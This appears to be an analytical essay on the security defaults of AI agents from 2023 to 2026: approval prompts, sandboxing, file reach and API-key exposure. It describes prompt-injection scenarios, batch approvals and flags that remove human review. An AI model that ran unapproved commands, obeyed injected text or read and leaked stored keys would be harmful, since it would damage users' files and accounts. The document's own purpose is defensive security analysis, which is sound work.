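# Permissive settings in the open AI agents of 2023 and their influence on later agents

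## The open agents of 2023 and the settings that governed them

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model choose and carry out actions in a loop, feeding each result back to the model. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can write a file, run a script or open a web page. Between March and September 2023, several free, open-source projects made agents, or the parts for building them, available to anyone with a computer and an account with a model provider such as OpenAI. Some could run commands without anyone checking them. Some ran code without isolating it from the rest of the machine, and at least two had users keep the keys to their paid accounts in a plain text file. Some later agents can also work unchecked. OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO*, for example, describes a mode in which OpenClaw runs commands on the user's machine without approval. This raises the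 question of whether the 2023 projects helped make unchecked operation normal.

Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-hosting site GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). The user gives the program a goal. According to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, the program then uses OpenAI's models to split the goal into tasks, put them in order, work through them and revise the list along the way. The project later dropped the hyphen from its name.

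BabyAGI came out of the same few days. Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle who told Kahn that he was not primarily a software developer, wanted to see whether GPT-4 could run a company by itself. He shared a prototype on Twitter on 28 March, and a friend named it as a joke on "artificial general intelligence". He put a pared-down version on GitHub, on 3 April according to noze's *BabyAGI*, a company blog post. That version had 105 lines of actual code, according to BabyAGI's README (the project's introductory file). Kahn noted that it wrote plans and text about the plans but did not carry them out. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to a version built with the LangChain toolkit, shows that this version also produces only a task list and no concrete results unless tools are added. Other developers soon attached tools that let BabyAGI act on the internet.

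Open Interpreter was released as open source on 14 July 2023, according to a software catalogue. Its early project page says that the program gives a model one function, which takes the name of a programming language and some code to run, and then streams the output to the user's terminal.

AutoGen is a framework, a set of parts from which developers build their own agents. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) first described it in August in *AutoGen*, a paper from Microsoft Research and three universities. Microsoft Research's announcement, also titled *AutoGen* (2023), followed on 25 September. A framework's default settings can spread further than those of a finished program, because a developer who leaves a default unchanged passes it on to everyone who uses the resulting product.

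People at the time worried mostly about things other than these programs' settings. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large OpenAI bill. Kahn added the risks of cyberattacks, fraud, misinformation and unintended purchases. Damage to the user's own files does not come up in Kahn's article, and the warning in BabyAGI's README is about heavy use of paid services.

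### One turn of the loop

The four projects differ a good deal in their code, but a turn in an agent that can act on a computer goes roughly like this:

1. The user states a goal, for example "tidy my Downloads folder".
2. The program sends the model the goal, a description of the available actions and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text that contains a proposed action, say a few lines of Python that list the files in the folder.
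3. The program either shows the action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it, or goes straight on. The pause is an approval prompt.
4. The program runs the action. The model only ever produces text; ordinary software turns that text into changes on a disk.
5. The program adds the output, error messages included, to the record and sends it to the model, which proposes the next action.

AutoGen gives the two halves of the loop to separate components. An "assistant" writes the code. A "user proxy" stands in for the person and either asks a human for input or runs the code, then returns the result to the assistant. In the flow Wu and colleagues illustrate, the proxy runs the code if the human enters nothing, so an empty answer works as permission. Auto-GPT also had a human in the loop, but its early instructions had the user type "y" to authorise a command, according to a surviving copy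 of its README.

The loop also needs a way to end. AutoGen's standard instructions tell the assistant to reply with the word "TERMINATE" when it has finished, and a developer can cap the number of automatic replies. BabyAGI's README describes an infinite loop in which the program takes the first task, has the model complete it, stores the result in a database, generates new tasks and reorders the list. It mentions no approval step. In the original version, the main risk to the user was the bill, because "completing" a task only meant writing more text. With access to a command line, the same loop could run harmful commands without anyone approving them.

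### Four settings and one untidy folder

Four settings determine how much harm an agent can do when a turn goes wrong: whether the user must approve its actions, where its code runs, which files it can reach, and where the user's keys and passwords are kept. A setting is more permissive if it lets the agent do more without the user's consent or gives it access to more.

Suppose the user wants the Downloads folder sorted and its duplicate files deleted. The model gets the job nearly right, but its deletion script starts one level too high and removes duplicates from the user's whole home folder. A photograph that belonged in two albums is now in only one, and a software project that needed the same file in two places stops working.

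An approval prompt shows the user a script before it runs, so a careful reader can spot a wrong path before the script deletes any files. Without the prompt, the user may not discover the loss until many turns later. In AutoGen, one parameter controls whether a person is consulted. Wu and colleagues had two agents solve mathematics problems unattended, then brought a person into the same system by setting "human_input_mode" to "ALWAYS". How much a prompt protects users depends on how carefully they read the code, and it does little for those who cannot read Python. The programmer Simon Willison has described a run in which Open Interpreter showed him some Python, asked yes or no, and then listed the largest files on his desktop. He pointed out that because the code runs directly on the machine, many things could go wrong for someone who presses "y" without reviewing it carefully.

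Willison describes host execution, in which the agent's commands run directly on the user's machine with the user's own rights. The faulty script can then delete anything in the home folder that the user could delete by hand. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container, that limits what running code can reach. If the sandbox holds only the Downloads folder, the script can delete only files in that folder. The user can still lose those files unless the sandbox works on a copy. Willison thought a sandbox was much more robust than scanning generated code for dangerous patterns, but conceded that sandboxing Python remained difficult.

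A workspace restriction sounds similar but is weaker. It is a rule in the agent's own code that confines file operations to one folder, and it covers only operations that pass through that code. The rule stops the agent's built-in file command from deleting files outside the folder, but it may not apply to a script that the agent runs on the host, because the script opens files directly. The restriction also gives users a reason to choose the looser setting, since someone who wants the agent to tidy their Downloads folder has to either move the files into the workspace or lift the restriction.

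An agent can do more harm by copying a user's keys than by deleting them. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to a paid service to identify the account to charge, and both BabyAGI and Auto-GPT had users write theirs into a plain text file named ".env". Deleting that file is a nuisance. But if an agent reads every text file it finds in order to decide where each belongs, and one of them holds keys or passwords, their contents go to the model provider and possibly into a log or an archive that the agent uploads to a shared drive. A copied key can't be recovered the way a deleted photograph can be restored from a backup, so the user has to cancel it and pay for whatever a stranger did with it in the meantime. A sandbox does not necessarily prevent this. An early Auto-GPT README gives a command for running the program in a container that can reach only one folder of the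 host but still receives the keys from the ".env" file.

How much harm one setting allows depends on the others. An agent that never asks for approval can do very little harm inside a disposable sandbox with no keys in it, but a lot if it runs on the host with access to a file of passwords.

Besides settings, Open Interpreter's developers relied on the model's own training, which their safety page names as a primary protection. They write that GPT-4 refuses to run a command that would erase the whole disk, but that models people run locally may have little such training. This training helps against plainly destructive commands but offers little protection against mistakes like the script in the Downloads example, which looks like a reasonable response to a reasonable request. A model that had detected the wrong path would not have written the script.

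Bad actions can also come from prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the file's contents as one run of text and can't reliably tell whose words to act on. If a file in the Downloads folder contained such text, the four settings would limit what its writer could achieve, much as they limit the damage from a mistake.

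### Defaults, options and advice

A default is the value a setting has if the user changes nothing. An option is a value the user can choose instead. A recommended practice is what the developers advise, whether or not the program does it by default.

By default, Open Interpreter asks for approval before it runs code, but it leaves isolation to the user. The "--auto-run" flag turns off the approval step. The developers call running the program in Docker, a widely used container system, "a great way" to avoid worrying about one's system, but the user has to set up the container, and the same page describes Docker support as experimental. Their code scanner is also off until the user turns it on, according to Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode*.

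The distinction matters most for Auto-GPT. Its best-known dangerous feature, the continuous mode that carries out every action without approval prompts, was an option that the developers marked "NOT recommended" in the AutoGPT user guide, so it is wrong to cite it as proof that Auto-GPT was permissive by default. The option may still have had an influence. People who see it in the documentation, where it has a skull beside its name, learn that an agent can run without approval, and some of them will want that. But showing that it shaped practice would require knowing how many people switched it on, and the documentation doesn't include that information.

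A framework's sample program can also influence which settings developers use. The quick-start code in Microsoft Research's *AutoGen* announcement creates an assistant and a user proxy in one line each and gives them a question about share prices, with a comment that this "triggers automated chat to solve the task". None of the lines mentions approval or where the code will run. A developer who copies them gets the library's default values, probably without learning that there were other options. Sample code that sets a value can spread that value just as well, even if it differs from the default.

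### Three claims that can fail separately

The idea that the projects of 2023 made insecure practice normal contains three claims.

Source code and documentation can mostly settle whether the defaults of 2023 were permissive, but only if they date from the right months. A guide to a later version of Auto-GPT cannot establish what a user got on 30 March 2023. Forks, which are copies of a project that other people keep under their own accounts, preserve some of the early instructions. The answer will also vary by setting. A program that asks first and then runs code on the host is strict about approval but permissive about isolation, and an average of the two would describe neither.

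The default settings of current agents are some evidence of whether practice today is permissive, but people change settings, and people who leave approval on may approve everything. Records of use are better evidence because they can show how often users turn approval off, how often they refuse an action, and what share of them work in a sandbox. Security advisories and incident reports show what can go wrong under a given configuration, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because people don't file reports when an agent works correctly.

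The causal claim, that the defaults of 2023 helped bring about today's practice, is the hardest to test, and it could be false even if the other two are true. Developers who have never heard of Auto-GPT might drop approval prompts because users tire of them, models make fewer mistakes, or a competitor dropped them first. Direct evidence of influence would be shared code, developers saying they modeled their work on an early project, or a setting that kept both its name and its value from one project to the next. Experiments can test whether defaults and repeated prompts change what people do. A positive result would make influence plausible, but it would not show that these particular projects influenced later agents.

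Even a shared name is weak evidence that one agent descends from another. Pozo Ramos, in *Open Interpreter*, describes the program's 2026 version as a fork of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This version runs commands in a sandbox and has configurable approval policies, but a "--yolo" switch removes both protections. The name dates from 2023, but the underlying code comes from OpenAI, with which the original project declared no affiliation.

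## Default settings in the 2023 projects

Auto-GPT changed so quickly in the spring of 2023 that any description of its defaults needs a date. According to the release notes, AutoGPT's *Auto-GPT v0.3.0*, the developers accepted 275 sets of changes in the little more than a week between versions 0.2.2 and 0.3.0. A setting that seems original to the project may have been only a few days old when someone first wrote about it.

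### Auto-GPT in its first weeks

The oldest surviving instructions seem to be those in an undated fork of Auto-GPT. They require only an OpenAI key, whereas Auto-GPT's README as of 9 April 2023 also requires a key for Pinecone, the database service it used as a memory. In both versions, the user starts the program from a terminal and types "NEXT COMMAND" after each action to let it continue. Both also describe continuous mode, which removes this approval step when the user adds "--continuous" to the starting command, and both include the developers' warning against using it. The approval step and the option to remove it therefore date from 9 April at the latest, and probably earlier.

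There is less evidence about isolation. Neither README mentions a container for the agent, a folder that confines its file operations, or a setting for shell commands (commands typed into a terminal, which can do almost anything on a machine that the user can). The instructions only describe running the program directly on the user's own machine, so any file operations in those weeks happened there. Two stricter settings, which keep shell commands off and confine file operations to a workspace, appear in files from the second half of April, but these files don't establish which settings a user had on 30 March.

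The developers warned users in general terms. Under the disclaimer in both READMEs, users accept all risks, including data loss and system failure, and agree to cover the developers' legal costs if a claim arises. Apart from the warning about continuous mode, the practical advice is mostly to monitor spending on the OpenAI account and set limits on it.

### One approval for ten commands

By the second half of April, users approved a command by typing a single letter. A later Auto-GPT README, which features a demo from 16 April, gives the new instructions, and a copy of Auto-GPT's main loop shows how they worked. The copy seems to predate version 0.3.0, which introduced plugins, because Auto-GPT's *PULL REQUEST TEMPLATE*, a form for proposing changes, still describes plugins as coming "within the week".

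Before each command, Auto-GPT prints the command's name and arguments, then waits for the user. Entering "y" runs the command, and "n" ends the program. Any other text goes to the model as feedback, and the command does not run. The program rejects an empty answer as invalid, so pressing Enter alone does not approve the command. This is stricter than the AutoGen flow described earlier, where an empty answer lets the code run.

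The prompt also offers "y -N", which approves N commands at once. Suppose a user asks Auto-GPT to compare five laptops and save a short recommendation. It first proposes a Google search for laptop reviews. The search looks harmless and the user has other things to do, so they enter "y -10".

1. The program sets a counter to 10, runs the search and lowers the counter to 9.
2. It sends the search results to the model, which proposes a second command, say to open one of the review pages. Because the counter is above zero, the program prints the command and runs it without waiting. The counter drops to 8.
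3. This repeats until the tenth command has run and the counter stands at 0. Before the eleventh command the program asks again.

When users approved ten commands at once, they had seen only the first, along with the model's stated thoughts about that step. Even a careful user could not have seen the other nine, because the model wrote each command only after reading the result of the one before. A user approving a written list of ten actions could at least have read the list.

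The timing of the approval adds another risk, because the user typed "y -10" before the agent had read any web page. The second command opens a page that a stranger wrote. If the page contains a prompt injection, commands three to ten may follow the stranger's instructions under the user's earlier approval. They could do anything the other settings allow, such as delete a file in the workspace, run a Python script, or post a tweet if the user has entered Twitter keys. A user who watches the terminal can still press Ctrl+C, but has little time to read each command because the program starts it immediately after printing it.

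The code sets no ceiling on N, so a user could enter "y -1000" and get something very close to continuous mode without passing any warning. Over ten commands, the discouraged continuous mode and an ordinary answer to the approval prompt differ by one reviewed command. Continuous mode with its optional limit set to 10 carries out ten commands without asking about any of them and then stops. With "y -10", the user sees the first command before it runs, and the program asks again after the tenth.

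The README does not caution against "y -N", and the program offered it every time it asked for approval. Approving one action with "NEXT COMMAND" took twelve characters, while approving ten with "y -10" took five. People remember continuous mode because it had the skull and the warning. But "y -N" may have done more to get ordinary users to approve actions they had not read. This is a guess based on the design of the prompt, and only records of use could confirm it.

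### What Auto-GPT could run, and where

Auto-GPT's settings template from this period contains the lines EXECUTE_LOCAL_COMMANDS=False and RESTRICT_TO_WORKSPACE=True, which turn off shell commands and restrict the agent's file operations to a folder called "auto_gpt_workspace". If a user deletes either line, Auto-GPT's configuration code falls back to the same value. These files come from a third party's copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs, so they may differ from the originals. But later AutoGPT documentation also gives False for shell commands, and AutoGPT's *Options*, a list of settings from a still later version, gives True for the workspace restriction.

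The configuration code treats a setting as on only if its value is exactly "True". Writing "true" for shell commands therefore leaves them off, which is harmless, but writing "true" for the workspace restriction switches it off when the user wanted it on.

When shell execution is off and the model tries a shell command, Auto-GPT returns a refusal instead of running it. The refusal message, found in Auto-GPT's command code, names the setting that would have to change and ends with "Do not attempt to bypass the restriction." That sentence is only a request to the model, but the program blocks the command whether or not the model complies. File downloads were also off, behind a flag that the developers labelled "Dangerous" in the command-line help.

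Python execution, however, was on by default. The command code ran Python files from the workspace without checking any setting, and the model could write such a file itself with another command. With the default settings, the agent could therefore write and run programs as long as the user entered "y" for each step. The download flag had a similar gap, because the same code did not check it before copying a whole code repository from the internet.

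Where Auto-GPT ran Python scripts depended on how the user had installed it. The file *execute_code.py* first checks whether Auto-GPT is already running inside a Docker container. On a native install, where it is not, the program starts a container just for the script and gives it read-only access to the workspace folder. When the script ends, the program collects the output and removes the container. If Docker is missing, the program does not run the script directly on the user's machine. It prints a suggestion to install Docker and returns an error to the model.

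When Auto-GPT is installed in a container, it detects that it is already inside Docker and runs the script as a child process in the same container as the agent. The script can change files in the workspace and access the agent's own files.

The two installs therefore had different weaknesses. The native install isolated generated Python from both the host and the agent, but the agent's own file commands ran on the host, where only a path check in Auto-GPT's code confined them to the workspace. The container install used Docker to isolate the agent from the host, but did not isolate the agent from the scripts it wrote. This was the developers' design, but researchers later found flaws in the isolation.

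On a native install, Auto-GPT ran shell commands directly on the host machine, without a container, if the user changed one setting from False to True. It moved into the workspace folder before running each command, but this did not confine the commands to that folder, because a shell command can name any path on the machine.

Later releases adjusted these settings without reversing them. AutoGPT's *Auto-GPT v0.4.1* lists Python execution inside a Docker install as new, although the April code already had a branch for it. The branch may not have worked reliably in between, in which case some Docker users could not run Python at all. The same release simplified the lists of allowed and denied shell commands, so by then users could permit only some shell commands. Auto-GPT's *Usage* guide shows how to switch off whole groups of commands, including code execution. The guide dates from version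 0.3.0 or later, because it describes a self-review feature new in that version. In a later guide, AutoGPT's developers advise against lifting the workspace restriction unless the agent runs in a sandbox.

Users in April had less guidance. The README from the second half of the month recommends a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one, for tasks with high security needs. But this advice appears under the instructions for people without access to GPT-4, where few readers worried about security would look.

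### Which processes could read the keys

Auto-GPT users made their ".env" file by copying a template and filling in their keys. The template has places for OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Hugging Face keys, database passwords, and four Twitter credentials. Users could leave most of these blank. Programmers had kept keys in such files for years, but it was new to have an agent writing and running its own code one folder away.

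When Auto-GPT starts, it reads these values as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system attaches to a running program. A program that starts another one normally passes on a copy of all of them. That rule, together with the code, determines what could read the keys:

- Any other program running under the user's account could normally open ".env", because it is an ordinary text file.
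- A Python script on a native install could not. The program gave the script's container the workspace folder and none of the variables.
- A Python script on a container install could. The README's command for starting the container passes the whole ".env" file into it, and the script inherits the variables from the agent. One line of Python prints them all.
- A shell command could, on either kind of install, once the user had turned shell commands on. On a native install it could also open the file itself, which sits one folder above the workspace.
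- A plugin could, since it is third-party code that runs as part of Auto-GPT.

Users who chose Docker to protect their computers made their files safer, but they also let generated scripts read their keys, which a native install would have prevented.

A script can leak a key by accident. If it prints its environment while debugging a failed connection, the program adds the output to the agent's record, sends it to the model's provider, and perhaps writes it to a log file. A script containing malicious code can send the keys out directly, because in a container install every script shares the agent's internet connection.

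The README of 9 April shows another way to store the Google and Pinecone keys. On Windows, users enter them with "setx", which saves a variable permanently for the user's account. Every program the user starts afterwards gets a copy of the keys, including programs unrelated to Auto-GPT.

Plugins gave Auto-GPT more to protect. In the notes for version 0.3.0, the developers invite others to write plugins that read a calendar or open a garage door, and such plugins usually need a login. The notes list no separate store for these logins, but they do list a change that loads ".env" as soon as the Auto-GPT package starts, which makes its contents available to any code that runs in the program afterwards. The program also warned about plugins that were not on an allowlist, so the developers had given some thought to untrusted plugins, but an allowlist controls which plugins load, not which keys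 each one can access.

### How readers met continuous mode

The warning about continuous mode hardly changed over the life of the project. In the early READMEs the mode is "not recommended", and from the second half of April the word "not" is in capitals. In every version the developers call the mode potentially dangerous and add that the agent may run forever or do things the user would not normally allow. The full list of changes in version 0.3.0 includes an option to change the "y" and "n" keys, but no legal warning for continuous mode. Any separate legal notice added in May 2023 came with a later release. The legal disclaimer present from the early weeks covers the whole program.

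The developers warned about continuous mode, but their examples made it easy to turn on. The README from the second half of April illustrates how to pass extra arguments to the Docker version with a command that turns on continuous mode. A reader who copies it gets an agent that never asks for permission, though it runs inside a container. A copy of the code also contains AutoGPT's *run_continuous.sh*, a script whose only purpose is to start the program in continuous mode.

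Some early readers quoted the warning as a sign of recklessness. Others were glad to see people find out what such agents could break while the models were still too weak to do much damage.

ByteXD's tutorial *Getting Started with Auto-GPT for Beginners* tells new users that Auto-GPT asks for approval at every step by default and that they can let it run for a number of steps without asking. It advises caution with continuous mode because an unsupervised agent may hit the same error repeatedly and use up the user's money. It therefore recommends spending limits, although its writer had spent only $1.59 in a week. Kahn's reporting from the time raised the same concern about bills.

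The installation notes of decyphertek, a hobbyist site, contain no warnings and describe continuous mode as an optional way to run the program "nonstop to solve the problem". They also start the program with "sudo", which on Linux gives it administrator rights, and so more power over the machine than the user normally has. The shell setting and the workspace restriction still apply, but the approval prompt is gone, and any mistake in the remaining protections can do more damage.

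Cugunov's *Unlocking the Power of Auto-GPT and Its Plugins* (2024) has a section on the mode that runs without human approval, and lists research tasks, content generation and code compilation as uses. He calls the mode powerful but urges caution because no human checks the steps. Among the risks, he names false output, endless loops and runaway costs. He advises users to set clear goals and limits, watch the logs, and have a kill switch, a usage cap and a sandbox ready. The book, published in September 2024, treats running without approval as a technique to learn with suitable precautions, although the project's own guide still told people not to use it.

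Three guides are a small sample, and they were not chosen systematically. They do show that some users got a weaker version of the developers' warning, or none, and that people who passed it on tended to think about what the agent would cost to run before they thought about the risk to files.

### Open Interpreter

Open Interpreter kept its approval prompt on by default and left isolation to the user. The safety page that documents this mentions Mistral's models, the first of which appeared in September 2023, so it describes the program at least two months after its July debut. Willison's account in *Open Interpreter* shows that the same arrangement was still in place in November 2024, when the program asked him for an OpenAI key by default.

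Open Interpreter's "--auto-run" flag, or "-y" for short, turns off the approval prompt for the whole session. The letter is easy to misread because its meaning differs between projects. Typing "y" at Auto-GPT's prompt approves one command, and in the later AutoGPT guide "-y" only skips some questions when the program starts.

Open Interpreter's code scanner is part of a feature called safe mode, which is "off" by default. When safe mode is set to "ask", the program offers to scan each piece of code, and when it is set to "auto", the program scans without asking. The scanner, semgrep, searches code for patterns associated with vulnerabilities. The basic installation does not include it, but users can install it with Open Interpreter or add it later.

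Turning safe mode on also disables automatic running. The developers evidently did not want users to treat a scan as a substitute for reading the code, which was sensible, since a pattern search won't detect that a well-written script is deleting the wrong folder. But anyone who wants the agent to work unattended has to leave safe mode off, so the sessions with no human review also have no scanner.

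The same documentation also suggests adding an instruction for the model to check software packages with a tool called guarddog before installing them. This is weaker than having the program run the scan itself, because it works only if the model follows the instruction. For stronger protection, the developers offer E2B, a service that runs the Python code on a remote machine, as an alternative to Docker. Both E2B and Docker take extra setup.

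None of these measures confines the agent to a folder. Until the later rebuild introduced a sandbox, the program gave users who kept the default settings only one safeguard, the chance to read the code before pressing "y". Beyond that, they depended on the model's training.

### AutoGen moves code into Docker

AutoGen's isolation defaults were looser at first. Its maintainers changed them in version 0.2.8, released in January 2024, and explained the change in an announcement. Until then, the agents that run code, usually the user proxy, had code execution on by default and ran the code wherever AutoGen itself was running. If a developer had not put AutoGen inside a container, the code ran directly on the host machine.

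From version 0.2.8, AutoGen's "use_docker" parameter defaults to True. AutoGen starts a container, runs the new code in it and shuts it down. If Docker is not running, the developer gets an error and must either start Docker or explicitly allow local execution. Auto-GPT's native install had handled Python scripts in much the same way nine months earlier.

If AutoGen is already inside a container, however, it runs the code there instead of starting another. This protects the host, but generated code may then be able to read any keys the developer has passed into the container, as in Auto-GPT's container install.

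The maintainers' main reason was that users, especially new ones, could easily overlook the risks of running code locally. They conceded that not everyone cares about this when first trying AutoGen, and kept the opt-outs simple. A developer can set "use_docker" to False for one agent, or set the environment variable AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER to False for all of them. Another setting turns code execution off entirely. The maintainers said they wanted users to know that code would run locally and to think about it before allowing it.

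The announcement is evidence that the people who ran the project thought the default mattered, since they changed it even though they called the update a "breaking change", a programmers' term for one that can stop existing programs from working. It cites no incident, so it is not evidence that the old default had caused harm.

The default for "use_docker" probably had a wide reach. The sample code in the announcement names a working folder but does not set "use_docker". Before version 0.2.8, such code ran on the developer's machine. After an upgrade, the same code tries to use Docker, even if the developer has changed nothing and does not understand the setting. Developers who stayed on an older version kept the old behaviour, and a tutorial that set "use_docker" to False would still lead readers to run code locally after the default had changed.

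The update did not change the approval setting, "human_input_mode", which still determined whether a person saw the code before it ran. A container limits the damage a script can do, but an unread script may still be wrong.

### Where the defaults were permissive

BabyAGI is an exception in the table below. It had no approval step, but the original version only wrote text, so there was nothing dangerous to approve until other developers added tools.

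| Project and period | Approval | Place of execution | File reach | Keys | How to loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT, by 9 April 2023 | User types "NEXT COMMAND" after each action | Program runs on the host | No limit in the README | ".env" file; some in variables saved for the user's account | "--continuous" |
| Auto-GPT, second half of April, native install | "y" for each command | Agent on the host; Python in a separate container; shell off | Agent's file commands stay in the workspace; scripts can only read it | ".env"; hidden from Python scripts | "y -N"; "--continuous"; change the shell or workspace setting |
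| Auto-GPT, second half of April, container install | "y" for each command | Agent and Python in the same container; shell off | Workspace is the only folder shared with the host | ".env", passed into the container; visible to Python scripts | Same as native install |
| Open Interpreter, late 2023 | Yes or no before code runs | Host | Everything the user's account can reach | User supplies a key for OpenAI's models | "--auto-run" |
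| AutoGen before 0.2.8 | Depends on "human_input_mode" | Wherever AutoGen runs, often the host | Everything AutoGen can reach | Developer supplies them in the model configuration | Code already runs locally |
| AutoGen from 0.2.8, January 2024 | Depends on "human_input_mode" | Docker container, or an error | What the container can reach | Developer supplies them in the model configuration | Set "use_docker" or AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER to False |
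| BabyAGI, original version | None | Runs no generated code | None through tools | ".env" | Add tools |

The 2023 projects' defaults were most clearly permissive on isolation. This was true of Open Interpreter, and of AutoGen until January 2024. It was only partly true of Auto-GPT. By late April, Auto-GPT disabled the shell by default and ran Python in a container, but an agent run natively stayed on the host, restricted by a path check. The surviving instructions for Auto-GPT's 30 March version show no sign of a sandbox, but they also don't show that the agent could run code.

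Auto-GPT and BabyAGI both had a permissive default for API keys, storing them in a plain ".env" file, though this was common practice well outside AI. Keys were most exposed in Auto-GPT's container install, where scripts the agent generated inherited every key.

Auto-GPT and Open Interpreter, the two projects that ordinary users were most likely to run on their own machines, both asked for approval before acting by default. The claim that the 2023 projects had permissive defaults is therefore wrong about approval in these two cases, and a later agent that runs without approval by default cannot have copied that default from either of them. If its developers took the idea from Auto-GPT, they took it from one of two optional settings. Users could turn off approval with a flag, which came with a warning, or type a number after "y" to approve several steps at once, which came with no warning.

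## Default settings in the agents of 2025 and 2026

Unlike Auto-GPT and Open Interpreter, OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default. It is a personal assistant that users install on their own computer and instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. A program called the gateway runs continuously, passing each message to a model and carrying out the actions the model chooses.

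Auto-GPT in the second half of April 2023 is a useful baseline for comparing OpenClaw and the other recent agents. On a native install, it asked the user for approval before every command, kept shell access disabled, ran Python in a container, restricted its own file commands to one folder and hid the user's keys from the scripts it wrote.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw's *Security*, as it stood in July 2026, says that commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts by default, on the assumption that one trusted person operates the gateway. It describes this as "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user experience, and not a vulnerability by itself. OpenClaw's guide of May 2026 describes the same default in nearly the same words.

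Two settings control how OpenClaw runs commands. "Security" determines which commands may run: none, those on a list, or all of them. "Ask" determines when OpenClaw pauses to ask the user: never, when a command is missing from the list, or every time. "Security" defaults to "full" and "ask" to "off", so OpenClaw may run any command without asking.

These values became the default in version 2026.4.2, released in early April 2026. In the release notes, OpenClaw's maintainers write that commands on the host now "default to YOLO mode", and give no reason. They list this among the ordinary changes, and the section for breaking changes covers only two plugin settings that moved. AutoGen's maintainers had called their switch to Docker a breaking change. Both projects used the term in its normal sense, since removing a prompt does not stop existing programs from working. But users get a more prominent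 warning under this convention when a project tightens a default than when it loosens one.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, users can tighten the policy in OpenClaw's configuration or in a separate approvals file, and the stricter of the two applies. The file also sets a fallback for when a prompt is due but OpenClaw has no screen to show it on, for instance because the companion app is closed. In May, OpenClaw's developers gave the fallback as "full", which lets the command run, but by July it was "deny". This change only protects people who have turned prompts on, since no prompt is ever due under the default.

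OpenClaw's developers recommend a stricter setting for coding agents than their default. *Permission modes*, in OpenClaw's documentation, recommends a mode called "auto", which runs commands on the user's list, sends the others to an automatic reviewer, and asks a person only about those the reviewer cannot safely approve. OpenClaw's users have to change a setting to follow this advice, whereas Auto-GPT's default already matched its developers' advice on approval.

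Ready-made configurations can also mislead users. In the security guide, "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds" blocks shell commands and restricts file operations to the workspace. "Secure baseline (copy/paste)" keeps strangers away from the gateway but does not address command execution, so anyone who copies it keeps the no-prompt default despite the word "Secure" in the title. A note beneath it does recommend a sandbox and tool restrictions for agents that serve other people. OpenClaw's audit command warns about the "full" setting. Its automatic repair option closes open chat groups, hides secrets in logs and tightens file permissions, but does not change the approval settings.

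OpenClaw's sandbox is off unless the user turns it on. Without it, tools run on the host, as OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains. The setting for where commands run is set to "auto", which selects a sandbox if one is available and the host if not. With the sandbox off, "auto" always means the host, though a user might take it to mean that OpenClaw picks a safe place. Choosing "sandbox" is safer because the command then fails if no sandbox exists.

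Default file access is similarly broad. OpenClaw's default settings restrict only its patch tool, which edits existing files, to the workspace. The user must set another option to restrict the tools that read, write and edit files, and neither restriction covers shell commands. In the Downloads example, the script that starts one level too high would run immediately and delete duplicates throughout the user's home folder.

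OpenClaw keeps its keys and records in a hidden folder, "~/.openclaw". One file holds API keys and login tokens for model providers, and a subfolder holds credentials for services such as WhatsApp. The folder also holds full session transcripts, which can include pasted passwords, file contents and command output. The developers recommend permissions that let only the user's own account open these files. These permissions keep out other people who share the computer, but they don't stop the agent, because its commands run under the same account. With the default settings, a successful prompt injection could make the agent read its own keys and send them away without a person seeing the command first. The developers advise users to keep secrets where the agent can't reach them, which is hard to do without the sandbox.

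Because OpenClaw receives messages, it needs a network address to listen on, a setting that Auto-GPT did not need. The default is the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can use, and the gateway refuses connections without valid credentials. A gateway that strangers can reach over the internet is therefore not running on the documented defaults. Its owner may have chosen a wider address or published the port from a Docker container, which can bypass the host's usual firewall rules. The assistant also ignores direct messages from unknown senders until the user approves the sender with a pairing code.

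These are the defaults as of July 2026, and OpenClaw changes quickly. In the notes for version 2026.8.1, for example, its developers describe a page where users can see and revoke the standing permissions of recurring tasks.

### Claude Code moves from prompts to a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This was close to Auto-GPT's rule, except that Claude Code could read and search files without asking. The shell was also available from the start, so the approval prompt was the main protection.

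Users who tired of the prompts had two alternatives. They could turn on a built-in sandbox, but they had to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that required the network or the host broke the isolation. Or they could start the program with "--dangerously-skip-permissions", which turns on a bypass mode that Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. The flag's name includes the warning, so anyone who copies the command into a tutorial copies the warning too. Auto-GPT's "--continuous" flag had no warning in its name, and some guides to it left the warning out.

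According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, a rule forbidding a command still blocks it in bypass mode. But bypass mode does let Claude Code write to protected paths, where writes are otherwise almost never approved automatically.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a third alternative, auto mode, as a preview. Instead of the user approving actions at a prompt, a classifier model decides which to allow and which to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users with a pinned default kept it, while others who had chosen a different mode might be asked once whether to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on these plans for the extra tokens the classifier uses, which removed a financial reason to prefer bypass mode.

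Enterprise customers, and people who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, still had to opt in. Anthropic planned to change their default the following month. In an update on 22 October, it said that auto mode would become the default the next week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It also promised to email Enterprise administrators before their default changed, which suggests that the Enterprise change was still to come, although the planned month had passed. The update does not mention the API.

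Claude Code's configuration files still use the value "default" for the old mode, now called Manual. On a Pro plan, setting the mode to "default" therefore selects Manual, which is not the default mode on that plan.

Anthropic justifies the change by saying that users approve 97% of prompts and that paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. It compares the classifier with people as they usually behave. Anthropic had earlier conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

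### How auto mode decides

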